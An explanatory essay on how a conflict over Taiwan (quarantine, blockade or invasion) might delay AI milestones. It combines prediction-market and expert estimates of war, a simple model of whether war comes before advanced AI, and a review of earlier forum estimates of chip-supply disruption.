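# AI timelines if there is a war over Taiwan: what forecasts have said and what they leave out

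## What does it mean to forecast AI on the assumption of a war?

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island off its coast, as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Factories on the island make most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI, so a war there could change when advanced AI arrives. Few forecasters have tried to estimate the size of that change.

### AI timelines and their milestones

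An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance that this happens by the end of one year and a 50 per cent chance by the end of a later one. People usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. The milestone may be an automated coder, which can take over the programming work at an AI company; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which surveys define in different ways; or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outdo the best humans at nearly all mental work.

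Forecasters who agree about the pace of AI can still publish different dates because they choose different milestones. Suppose two forecasters both expect an automated coder in 2030 and AGI in 2033. If one publishes the first date and the other the second, a reader who takes both as dates for "the arrival of advanced AI" will think they disagree by three years. The choice of milestone matters even more when a forecast assumes a war, because a war in 2031 would come too late to delay the coder but early enough to delay AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, bases its argument on the possibility that a war comes before the AI milestone. Some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, now have median dates for ASI in the 2030s, which leaves several years in which a war could come first. The post concedes that anyone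 confident of ASI well before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

### How an AI chip gets made

Making an AI chip takes four steps. A firm such as Nvidia or Google designs the processor. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates it in a factory called a fab. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Memory makers, mostly in South Korea, supply the fast memory the processor needs. Finally, advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into a finished AI accelerator. Fabrication and packaging both happen mostly in Taiwan, and a processor fabricated elsewhere must still be packaged before it can be used.

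Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI, which forecasters measure in operations. A war would first reduce the yearly flow of new chips. The compute stock, meaning all AI chips in working order at a given time, is mostly in data centres far from Taiwan and would keep running. The surviving share is the fraction of pre-war AI chip output that continues after the war begins. If it is low, there could be a pause, a period in which the compute available to leading developers does not grow. AI could still improve during a pause through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance from less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. It is usually counted in factors of ten, so ten times as many chips combined with methods ten times as efficient would count as two.

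### Quarantine, blockade, invasion

Conflict over Taiwan could take place at three levels. The lowest, a quarantine, need not involve any fighting. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a quarantine as an operation, led by law enforcement, to control sea or air traffic in a particular area. In the study's limited version, China announces new customs rules, gives shippers 48 hours' notice, and then posts more than ten patrol vessels off Kaohsiung, the port through which an estimated 57 per cent of Taiwan's maritime trade entered in 2022. China's coast guard searches one or two ships in a week, and then the operation begins to wind down. Finished AI chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so this kind of quarantine might barely affect the supply of compute, although CSIS notes that China could extend the controls to aircraft.

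In a blockade, the military leads and blocks sea and air traffic by force. Lin, Hart and colleagues, in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, quote a Chinese military textbook that gives the aim as "to sever enemy economic and military connections with the outside world". They describe three versions. In the mildest, ships and aircraft enforce an exclusion zone around the island. The second adds sea mines at the entrances to the main ports. The most severe, which Lin and colleagues consider the most plausible, begins with missile strikes on Taiwan.

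Analysts disagree on how tight a blockade has to be. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade* describes a halt to all shipping and air traffic, whereas Lin and colleagues think that cutting trade into Taiwan by half would do serious harm, especially if fuel stops arriving. Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and reportedly holds less than two months of coal and natural gas for its power stations. Fabs need steady electricity, so a long blockade could stop chip production even if no missile hits a fab.

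An invasion is an attempt to occupy the island. War on the Rocks describes it as a large amphibious operation in which China's forces seek control of the air and sea, break through the coastal defences, hold a beachhead and seize key territory. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) also lists a "firepower strike" among China's options. A bombardment without a blockade or landing does not fit neatly into any of the three levels.

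"A war over Taiwan" is therefore too vague a condition for a forecast. Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near*, holds that a complete forecast unambiguously states an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. The event a forecast depends on should be defined just as clearly, since one forecaster may count a naval blockade as war and another only a landing. International law offers limited help, because von Sydow treats whether a blockade amounts to an act of war as a dividing line between lighter and heavier blockades.

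Conflicts at the same level can also differ in where they start, who joins and how long they last. Stares and Sacks, in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, argue that hostilities could spread to Taiwan from the South China Sea, the East China Sea or the Korean Peninsula, could draw in Japan and the Philippines among others, and could be "short and sharp" or long and regional. These differences matter a lot for AI, since a war that spread from Korea would endanger the memory makers as well as the fabs. Conflicts can also escalate from one level to the next. A blockade that fails to break Taiwan's resistance, for example, may turn into an invasion. A forecaster who gives each level its own probability therefore has to class a conflict by the highest level it reaches to avoid counting it twice.

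### The forecast as a weighted sum

A forecast that allows for war is an average of two forecasts, one for worlds with a war and one for worlds without, each weighted by its probability:

P(milestone by t) = P(war) × P(milestone by t, given war) + P(no war) × P(milestone by t, given no war)

Here t is any date of interest. The term "milestone by t, given war" is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one event on the assumption that another has happened. As an invented example, if the chance of war is 20 per cent, and the chance of the milestone by 2035 is 40 per cent with a war and 70 per cent without, then the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.64. War would lower the chance of the milestone by 30 points, but the possibility of war lowers the overall forecast by only six, from 70 to 64 per cent. A headline timeline is therefore a poor guide to when the milestone would arrive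 if there were a war.

A forecaster who has never considered a war over Taiwan has in effect published the 70. If the forecaster has considered it, the published figure is the 64, which already includes the risk of war, so subtracting a wartime delay from it would count the war twice. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* therefore asks forecasters to say when they leave such shocks out.

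Forecasters can also use the formula to find out what they believe. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, someone first gives a statement a probability of about 10 per cent. They then estimate the probability of a related event, and of the statement with and without that event, and these estimates imply a probability of 13 per cent for the statement. According to the post, the mismatch suggests that the event mattered and that the first guess had not allowed for it. The forecasting platform Metaculus lets users do the same with dates: they answer a yes-or-no question and enter one probability distribution for each answer. As Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains, only the branch that comes true receives a score, so a forecaster's war and no-war branches can never both be tested.

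The war has to begin before AGI arrives, since a later war cannot have delayed it. But the condition "a war begins before AGI" also introduces a distortion, because a later arrival leaves more years in which a war can begin. In an example, again with invented numbers, AGI arrives in 2029 in half of all worlds and in 2037 in the other half, and war has no effect on either date. The chance of a war before AGI is 10 per cent in the early worlds and 40 per cent in the late ones. Early worlds then make up only 20 per cent of the worlds with a war before AGI, but 60 per cent of the rest. War appears to make early AGI much less likely, even though it has no effect on when AGI arrives in this example.

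A fixed window avoids most of this, as in the condition "a blockade or invasion begins by the end of 2028, and the milestone has not arrived by then". Worlds that have already reached the milestone by then form a separate group, and the no-war term includes worlds where a war starts in 2029 or later. A fuller version of the formula would give each year and each level of conflict its own term, with weights that add up to one. The wording of the condition also determines which events count as war. If a question covers only invasions, a year-long blockade counts as "no war". *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says the invasion markets on Manifold, a prediction-market site, probably work this way.

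### Conditional forecast and causal effect

The causal effect of the war is the difference between the arrival date with the war and what that date would have been in the same world without it. Comparing the two branches of the weighted sum does not give this difference, because the worlds in them may have differed before any war began.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains why. The probability of A given B is how often A occurs among the cases where B occurs. Observing B also gives information about what caused it. Intervening to bring B about overrides those causes, so it gives no such information. In the encyclopedia's example, a hidden potassium deficiency makes a woman named Cheryl likely both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines, but the bananas do not cause the migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 per cent if she has eaten a banana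 and 12 per cent if she has not. If someone made her eat one or stopped her from eating one, the chance would be 26 per cent either way.

Rapid AI progress could have the same role as the deficiency. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that developments in AI might change China's thinking about whether and when to attack. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade because the United States is ahead in compute. If fast progress makes war more likely, it will be more common in worlds with a war than in worlds without one. The table shows 100 imaginary worlds in which any war starts in 2028 and delays the milestone by two years. All the numbers in it are invented.

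| Pace of AI before 2028 | Worlds with a war | Milestone arrives | Worlds without a war | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 2032 | 30 | 2030 |
| Slow | 5 | 2040 | 45 | 2038 |
| All worlds (average date) | 25 | 2033.6 | 75 | 2034.8 |

On average, the milestone arrives 1.2 years earlier in the worlds with a war than in those without one, even though the war delayed it by two years in every world where it happened. The causal effect is the difference between the same 25 worlds with and without the war. Without it, their average date would be 2031.6 instead of 2033.6. The conditional averages are still the right ones for the weighted sum, because weighting them by 0.25 and 0.75 gives 2034.5, the true average over all 100 worlds.

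If the war is dated before the milestone, the milestone cannot have caused the war, but a hidden cause could still have led to both. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), discusses a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The implied chance was 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 per cent if it did not. A no-fly zone might well have raised the risk, or it might only have revealed that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood and likely to take other dangerous steps. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, also by Dynomight, quotes a 2013 warning by the economist Robin Hanson that a decision can reveal what the people who made it know. A Chinese decision to attack could, for instance, be a sign that Beijing had learned how close an American company was to some milestone.

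The difference between the two quantities depends on why the war starts. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives a decent chance of a conflict unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. If the fast and slow worlds in the table had the same 25 per cent chance of war, the averages would be 2036 with a war and 2034 without, and the gap would equal the true delay. An accidental clash in the South China Sea that spread to Taiwan, one of the routes Stares and Sacks describe, would be fairly close to this case.

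Where AI does play a part in the decision, a forecaster can compare cases with the same pace of AI before the war. In the fast row of the table, the dates are 2032 with a war and 2030 without one, which gives the two-year delay again. This works in general if the forecaster holds fixed the right background factors, none of them an effect of the war. Dynomight doubts that people can often do this, because they have to include everything that influences both events and nothing that comes after the first. For example, a forecaster can hold fixed the pace of AI before the war, but not the number of chips sold in the year after it, because that would remove much of the delay they want to measure.

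Someone planning for a world already at war needs the conditional forecast, which should take into account what the outbreak suggests about how fast AI had been moving. The causal effect is needed to answer whether preventing the war would bring AI sooner. Forecasters estimate that effect when they take an existing trend, remove Taiwan's chips from it and calculate the new date. To turn the result into a conditional forecast, they also have to judge what sort of world the war would have broken out in.

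## How likely is a war before advanced AI arrives?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the start of 2026, makes the main argument that war may come before advanced AI. Its author thinks most AI forecasts assume that a conflict with China would largely be about AI. In one scenario the post mentions, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so only because the United States has launched cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. The author thinks China could easily act years earlier for reasons of its own.

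### Why war might come first

The post's evidence is mostly military, and none of it concerns AI. China is building barges like the floating harbours the Allies used in Normandy, and it practises landings with civilian vehicle ferries. Its exercises around Taiwan have become frequent enough that one could quickly turn into a blockade. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is often said to want to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027, its centenary. China's leaders may also think that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken the country relative to the United States, which would make the next few years their best chance. Xi Jinping is 72, and the author suspects he would like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

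When the author wrote, traders on Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The author, who claims no expertise on China, thought the 2027 figure was a bit high and had bet against it.

The argument also depends on AI progress being slow enough for a war to come first. The author thinks it was reasonable to ignore wars unrelated to AI while many people expected takeoff (the rapid acceleration in AI progress that ends in ASI) in about 2027. The post originally said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected takeoff in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that this was a misleading summary of the group's new model. He linked to a graph of his and his colleague Eli Lifland's timelines.

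The author had relied on a version of the model with Lifland's median settings, in which an automated coder arrives in 2031 and ASI in 2034. The author apologised, limited the claim to some of the forecasters, and conceded that even a median in the early 2030s leaves half the probability before that date. Another commenter thought the mistake hardly mattered. They read Kokotajlo and Lifland as each giving an automated coder at most a 27 per cent chance of arriving by January 2028, and less than 40 per cent by January 2029. On either forecast, an invasion in January 2027 would therefore probably come before the automated coder.

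Those forecasts have since changed. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thinks the coder is more likely than not to exist by January 2029, so the commenter's second figure no longer describes his view. For anyone who shares his timeline, the post's argument is now weaker, though how much weaker depends on how likely a war is in the next few years.

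### Estimates of the chance of conflict

The invasion estimates use a fairly strict definition. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* takes its result from a Metaculus question, which counts an invasion only if at least 1,000 PLA personnel have been deployed to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Blockades do not count, nor does seizing an outlying island such as Kinmen. In *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, casens (2022) asked Metaculus forecasters for a probability for each of several deadlines, and 886 people had answered by November 2025. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) had only 90 forecasters.

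Polymarket, unlike Manifold, uses real money. TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reports Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2027. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026), the contract can settle on official confirmation from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of the Security Council, or on a consensus of credible reporting.

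The deadlines differ, so the last column of the table converts each probability into the constant yearly rate that would produce it.

| Source | Event and deadline | Date of estimate | Probability | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines* | Invasion by end of 2027 | About January 2026 | 22% | 12% |
| Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines* | Invasion before 2030 | About January 2026 | 37% | 12% |
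| Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | May 2026 | 32% | 11% |
| Polymarket, in TradingPedia | Invasion by end of 2027 | June 2026 | 15.5% | 11% |
| Metaculus, question by casens | Invasion before 2028 | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Blockade before 2030 | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Blockade before 2035 | November 2025 | 70% | 13% |

Four months without an invasion could explain most of Manifold's fall from 37 to 32 per cent. At a constant monthly risk, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the figure to about 34 per cent.

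The larger disagreement is between the markets and Metaculus. Manifold's traders and the Metaculus forecasters are predicting the same event, but the traders' price implies about twice the yearly rate. The different deadlines could explain some of this gap, because the danger may be greater in 2028 and 2029 than before. Another possible reason is that traders have little to gain from correcting a price that is somewhat too high. In June 2026, someone who thought the true chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 10 per cent could have bet against one on Polymarket, paying 84.5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is no invasion. Their expected profit would have been about 4 per cent a year before interest, with the money tied up for eighteen months. That market was also small, with $916,064 traded in total at the time.

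The forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, also disagree widely. According to a commenter on Manifold, they gave a 43 per cent chance that China would attempt an invasion by 2030, with individual estimates ranging from 20 to 70 per cent. On another Metaculus question, 59 forecasters gave a 13 per cent chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. A failed invasion could matter as much for AI as a successful one, since either could stop the fabs.

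Forecasters generally consider a blockade more likely than an invasion. The 40 per cent for a blockade cannot be added to the invasion figures because they overlap. It is also weakly supported, since copies of the page from June and November 2025 show the same 90 forecasters and the same two probabilities, which suggests that few people were updating their answers.

Specialists mostly consider an invasion in the next two years less likely than the markets do. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the Economist Intelligence Unit, which in May 2026 still considered a deliberate invasion unlikely and named possible American intervention as the biggest deterrent. It also quotes the China analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March that by purging the top of the military, China's leadership had in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years.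 Asia Society expects the status quo to continue through 2026. US intelligence has assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, according to the news-analysis site Narrative Gap.

A government with no plan to attack can still end up at war. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, agrees that the PLA is unprepared but points out that China has gone to war unprepared before. Mao sent light infantry into Korea against much stronger American forces in 1950, months after the civil war ended, and China fought India in 1962, just after a catastrophic famine. In both cases China's leaders believed they faced an immediate threat. ICDS therefore expects Xi to hold back in the coming years if Taiwan does not declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines.

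Specialists seem more concerned about the longer term. In the forecasts from 2013 to 2023 that von Sydow reviewed, many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, though they rated the overall risk of war as low. According to an automated comment on Manifold, 63 per cent of experts in a CSIS survey called an invasion "possible" within ten years. This figure is the share of experts who did not rule out an invasion, not the probability of one.

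Based on these estimates, a rate of about 5 per cent a year for an invasion is defensible, though it may be too high for the next two years. Market prices imply about 10 per cent a year. The only figure for a blockade is about 12 per cent.

### A race between two rates

A simple calculation turns these rates into a chance that war comes first. Let h be the yearly rate at which a war begins and a the yearly rate at which the AI milestone arrives. Assume for now that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other. The chance that neither has happened after t years is then e^(−(h+a)t). Whenever the first of the two does happen, the odds that it is the war are h to a, so:

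P(war first) = h / (h + a)

If the milestone has a constant annual rate a, the chance that it has not yet arrived falls to one half after ln 2 / a years. That point is the forecaster's median, so a = ln 2 / (years to the median). A median 3.5 years away, for example, gives a = 0.693 / 3.5, or about 0.198. If h is 0.05, the chance of war first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.198), or about 20 per cent.

The table counts from the start of 2027 and assumes that neither event has happened by then. The 5 per cent rate is illustrative, though it matches the Metaculus figure for an invasion, and the 12 per cent rate is close to its figure for a blockade. The last row is for someone who expects the milestone around mid-century.

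| Median date of the milestone | Years away | War first, at 5% a year | War first, at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, automated coder) | 1.5 | 10% | 21% |
| Mid-2030 (Lifland, automated coder) | 3.5 | 20% | 38% |
| Mid-2050 | 23.5 | 63% | 80% |

The post's title is therefore right for only one of the three forecasters, the slow one. But a 20 per cent chance of a war that could delay the milestone by years is still large enough to include in a forecast, and even 10 per cent is hard to ignore. The post expressly does not claim that a war is probable.

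The model run the author used gave a median of mid-2031 for the coder, which was 5.5 years away at the start of 2026. With a 5 per cent chance of war each year, the same formula gives a 28 per cent chance that war comes first. Lifland's newer median lowers that to 20 per cent, which weakens the argument. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because one is the output of a model and the other is Lifland's overall judgement. Some of the drop also comes from the year that passed in between.

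Later milestones leave more time for a war to start. In that model run, ASI arrived three years after the coder. If the same gap applied to Lifland's current date for the coder, the median date for ASI would be mid-2033, and the chance of a war coming first would be 32 per cent. A forecaster could therefore reasonably leave war out of a forecast for the coder but still need to include it in one for ASI.

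Neither rate is really constant. For the milestone, a constant rate puts too much probability on the next few months and on the distant future, while most forecasters expect a peak in between. If the date were instead known exactly, the chance of war first would be 1 − e^(−hT), where T is the number of years until that date. With h at 5 per cent a year, this gives 7 per cent for a milestone 1.5 years away, 16 per cent for 3.5 years and 69 per cent for 23.5 years. These figures are close to the first set, so the shape of the distribution matters less than its median.

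The rate of war could also change, for example if Hsiao is right that the purges have ruled out an invasion until about March 2028. If the rate is zero until then and 5 per cent a year afterwards, the three chances in the table fall from 10, 20 and 63 per cent to about 6, 16 and 61. Two years with no risk of war make a large difference on Kokotajlo's timeline, because they cover most of the period before his median, but almost none to a forecast for 2050. But Hsiao was referring to an invasion, and a blockade would require much less of a military whose senior commanders have just been purged.

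### Does the AI race make war more likely?

The calculation so far has assumed that progress in AI has no effect on the chance of war. That assumption is wrong if AI gives China a reason to attack. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, among others, had already noted that advanced AI and a war might arrive at about the same time, but that could be a coincidence.

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that the AI race turns Taiwan's chip industry from a protection into a motive for attack, because by taking the island, China could remove America's best hope of staying ahead in AI. The "silicon shield" is the old idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, since an attack would hurt everyone, China included. China would not need to capture a working fab to hold back the United States. If its leaders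 believed that advanced AI would decide which country dominates the next century, and that the United States was going to get there first, they might prefer destroying the fabs to waiting. An attack would also do less to slow the United States with each year of delay, as American companies install more chips that a war in Taiwan could not reach.

This motive depends on China's leaders believing both that AI will soon be decisive and that a war would leave China better off in AI. The post's author doubts that either government will take AGI seriously for some time. Even leaders who expect AI to be decisive could doubt that a war would help, because China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute and would almost certainly lose its legal access to American chips.

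China would also have less drastic options than an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that it could blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to chipmaking technology as part of a settlement. An AI motive may raise the chance of a blockade more than the chance of an invasion, because an invasion would probably wreck the chip factories and a blockade might not.

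The AI race could also make war less likely. The Economist Intelligence Unit believes the prospect of American intervention is the main deterrent. If so, American dependence on Taiwanese chips should strengthen deterrence by making Taiwan more valuable to Washington. This effect could fade as American companies move chip production to the United States.

AI may also have little influence on the likelihood of war. The events that Asia Society thinks Beijing might find destabilising include an official visit by Donald Trump to Taiwan or by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, to the United States, a formal deployment of American troops on the island, and new American security guarantees. All of these, like the purges and a declaration of independence, could happen however fast AI progresses.

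The evidence does not settle which effect is strongest, and the answer affects how likely war is to come first. Suppose the milestone will arrive in exactly 3.5 years and the rate of war is 5 per cent a year, which gives a 16 per cent chance of war first. If China's leaders notice only in the final year that the milestone is approaching, and the rate then triples to 15 per cent, the chance rises to 24 per cent. If greater American commitment to Taiwan instead cuts the final year's rate to 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 13 per cent.

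In the version where the rate triples, slightly more than half of the wars begin in the final year. By then the developers would already have most of the chips they needed, so a war would delay the milestone less than one that began in 2027 over a declaration of independence. A forecaster who thinks AI will provoke the war should therefore give war a higher probability but expect less delay from it on average. The delay would not be smaller if China recognised the stakes early, because it would then have the strongest reason to attack before those chips were made.

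## What have earlier discussions said a war would do to AI timelines?

A war before the milestone matters to a forecast only if it changes the milestone's date. People have guessed at the size of that change since at least 2022, mostly in forum posts and comments. Their figures range from 20 months to 15 years, but the lowest and highest are both estimates of how long chipmaking would take to recover, not of how long AI would be delayed.

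### Fifteen years without Taiwan's chips

In 2022 Jordan Schneider, a newsletter writer and podcast host, posted a conversation with two specialists on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. Eric Breckenfeld was director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Hassan Khan holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad made the boldest forecast in their introduction. If war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, they wrote, replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

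Breckenfeld asked listeners to imagine that Taiwan suddenly had no electricity. He said companies would start building fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea, which would take a few years at best. The new fabs might have poor yields, with too few working chips on each wafer. TSMC gets unusually high yields through know-how that it guards closely. In the worst case, the world would lose TSMC's engineers as well as its buildings, and newcomers would have to relearn what those engineers knew, leaving the industry "a decade behind, at least". Suppliers' staff also matter, because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has teams working alongside TSMC's. Khan recalled TSMC's leaders saying that an engineer who flies to Arizona to solve a problem loses two days and arrives jet-lagged.

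All this makes a slow recovery plausible, but it doesn't establish that recovery would take 15 years. Nobody in the conversation set out a schedule for rebuilding, and Breckenfeld's figure was a decade or more. Nobody said what "the level of the early 2000s" measures, either. If it means the number of chips, the fall might be little more than the loss of Taiwan's share, since TSMC accounts for over half of world production, according to the introduction. If it means computing power, nearly all production would have to stop, because a chip today is far more powerful than one from 2002. Schneider's replies to readers suggest that he meant something closer to the second. He wrote that even Samsung's and Intel's fabs could not produce chips without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace elsewhere. He didn't list the inputs or say how long each would take to replace.

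The conversation also concerns chips of every kind. The introduction cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the recent chip shortage, a shortfall of about 20 per cent, affected 169 industries and would take 0.5 to 1 per cent off economic growth. That is a reason to expect a severe recession if Taiwan's output disappeared, but it doesn't show how much AI progress would slow, because AI depends on a small and expensive part of chip production. Carmakers could lose most of their supply while AI companies outbid them for whatever advanced capacity survived, or the world could keep making most of its simpler chips but no AI accelerators.

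Breckenfeld came closest to a claim about AI when he said that Google and Amazon would stop building servers and have only the chips they already owned, so cloud computing would basically stop growing. That would be a pause in the sense used here, but he didn't say what AI developers could still achieve during it. Schneider described himself as fairly new to writing on AI timelines and invited readers to help him fit the analysis to that debate. His post gives no dates for AI milestones, with or without a war.

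One reader asked how much computing power TSMC and others produce each year compared with everything they made before, which such a date would depend on. The reader reasoned that if the world's computing power doubled every 18 months, the output of the latest 18 months would equal everything made earlier, and thought this too extreme to believe. Schneider did not answer this question, though he replied to others from the same reader, explaining that many fabs and suppliers cluster around the city of Hsinchu and that a fab cannot easily switch to a different kind of chip.

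If chips never wear out and yearly output grows by a factor g each year, the compute stock is this year's output, plus 1/g of that amount from last year, 1/g² from the year before, and so on. This year's output is then 1 − 1/g of the stock. If output doubles every 18 months, g is about 1.59 and the latest year accounts for 37 per cent of the stock. For AI the share may be much higher. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that the world's output of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and that AI's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so the output going to AI grows about 3.4-fold. At that rate, the latest year's output is 70 per cent of the stock, so the possibility that the reader found too extreme would be an understatement.

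If production stopped for a year, the stock would end the year at 63 per cent of what it would otherwise have been under the slower growth rate, or 30 per cent under the faster one. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so if production then resumed exactly where it had left off, every later level of compute would arrive one year late, whatever the growth rate. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the pause lasts and how quickly output recovers. A statement that production will be low for 15 years doesn't specify either for AI chips.

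Other forum users have thought such long setbacks unlikely. One commenter on the recent LessWrong post about war timelines noted that Schneider's figure dates from 2022, and that the United States has since worked to make its chip supply safer. TSMC's fab in Arizona is running and appears to be ahead of schedule. In a separate thread, someone called an estimate of ten years or more misinformed, because TSMC has fabs outside Taiwan and governments would put more effort into recovery than they did after the pandemic, perhaps using emergency powers such as the US Defense Production Act. Someone replied that the most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, and that a war would also badly disrupt shipping and industry in Japan and South Korea. These are good reasons to doubt the 15-year estimate, but no one in either thread offered a better one.

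### Would the fabs be captured or ruined?

In 2023, Yadav and Reason wrote a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might keep China from taking over its chip industry. They assumed that the chip factories would survive the start of an invasion, and they gave no date for advanced AI. One of the two then published a list of open questions, ranked by importance and by how easy it would be to make progress on them.

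The first question on the list was whether a victorious China could afford to keep the captured fabs running, and how the pace of AI would change if it chose not to. The second item was the possibility that Taiwan would destroy or sabotage its own fabs. The author expected this to affect AI significantly but didn't estimate by how much. Questions further down were how quickly Chinese AI would advance with Taiwan's chips, whether the United States would really destroy the fabs, how long Taiwan could hold out, and whether the fighting might wreck the fabs anyway.

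If China captured working fabs and could keep them supplied and staffed, world output might recover fairly soon, and the war would mainly change who received the chips. The first developer to reach the milestone might then be Chinese, but the date would change little. If the fabs were destroyed, nobody would get the chips and the milestone would come later for everyone. Breckenfeld argued in 2022 that China could destroy Taiwan's capabilities but not own them, because most of their value lies in engineers who would have little reason to work for an occupier. On that view, even an undamaged fab would produce very little.

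The question about sabotage, which concerns how far AI companies could rely on alternative suppliers, also mistakenly gives Nvidia and AMD as examples. Both depend on TSMC to make their chips, so they would lose their supply when their customers did. The alternatives would have to be other foundries, mainly Samsung and Intel.

Opinions differed on how good those alternatives were. In *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, Toews (2023) argued that only three companies could make chips anywhere near the leading edge, and that only TSMC could reliably make the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's H100, then the standard processor for training large models. He concluded that a conflict would "paralyze the global AI ecosystem", but he was describing the whole industry's dependence on TSMC and did not estimate a delay.

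A commenter on the EA Forum disagreed with a forecast that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by years. The commenter had the impression that Samsung was only about one generation of chip technology behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had used Samsung for its best processors as recently as a year or so earlier. If so, losing TSMC would mean somewhat worse chips, which is a much smaller setback than having none. But a rival that can make a good chip may not have the factories to make millions of them. The length of a pause depends heavily on how many chips Samsung and Intel could supply, which neither Toews nor the commenter addressed.

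### "A couple of years"

The first figure for a delay in AI itself came in a comment on an EA Forum post from about 2025, which estimated how much an invasion of Taiwan would add to the risk of a global catastrophe. One reader objected that the estimate left out the change in the chip supply, which was probably the most important effect because AI was the largest source of such risk. Another reader then sketched the argument in one line: an invasion destroys Taiwan's fabs, which pushes AI timelines back "a couple of years".

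The commenter introduced this claim with the word "naively" and asked for someone to make a more detailed case, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. The commenter gave no reason for choosing two years over one or five, and didn't account for the chips already in data centres, production outside Taiwan or any progress in methods during the shortage. Still, the claim has the right form because it links a particular event, an invasion that destroys the fabs, to a change in the date of advanced AI, although it doesn't specify a milestone.

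The readers in this exchange cared about the delay because it could affect safety, but they were unsure whether it would help. The commenter who suggested two years noted that a longer timeline is usually considered good because it gives researchers more time to make AI safe. But they suspected that China would have a larger share of advanced chips after the industry recovered, which would make the race closer and more dangerous. The reader who first objected added that an invasion might make an international agreement on AI either more or less likely. A third agreed that the chip supply probably mattered more than everything else in the estimate, but was not sure in which direction.

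A war could also slow American AI for financial reasons that have little to do with fabs. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* raises the possibility that a conflict could bring economic warfare severe enough to burst America's AI bubble, while China's AI industry became the world's best by 2030 or earlier. American developers would then be short of money to buy and run chips, whatever happened to the supply. This might delay the first arrival of the milestone very little if Chinese developers could take the lead in time, which the paper suggests only as one possible future.

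### Twenty months, and what might make it longer

The fullest discussion of effects is in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Its author describes this part as mostly speculation and would like people with more knowledge to model it properly. They think a conflict would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute. The post cites two outside estimates of the size of the disruption. Schneider and Prasad's is 15 years, which the author calls the more apocalyptic. The other, from a report the post links but doesn't name, is 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC.

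The longer figure is nine times the shorter one, and the author doesn't choose between them. The author also doesn't define catching up. For example, Samsung could match TSMC's best manufacturing process within 20 months and still make only a tenth as many chips.

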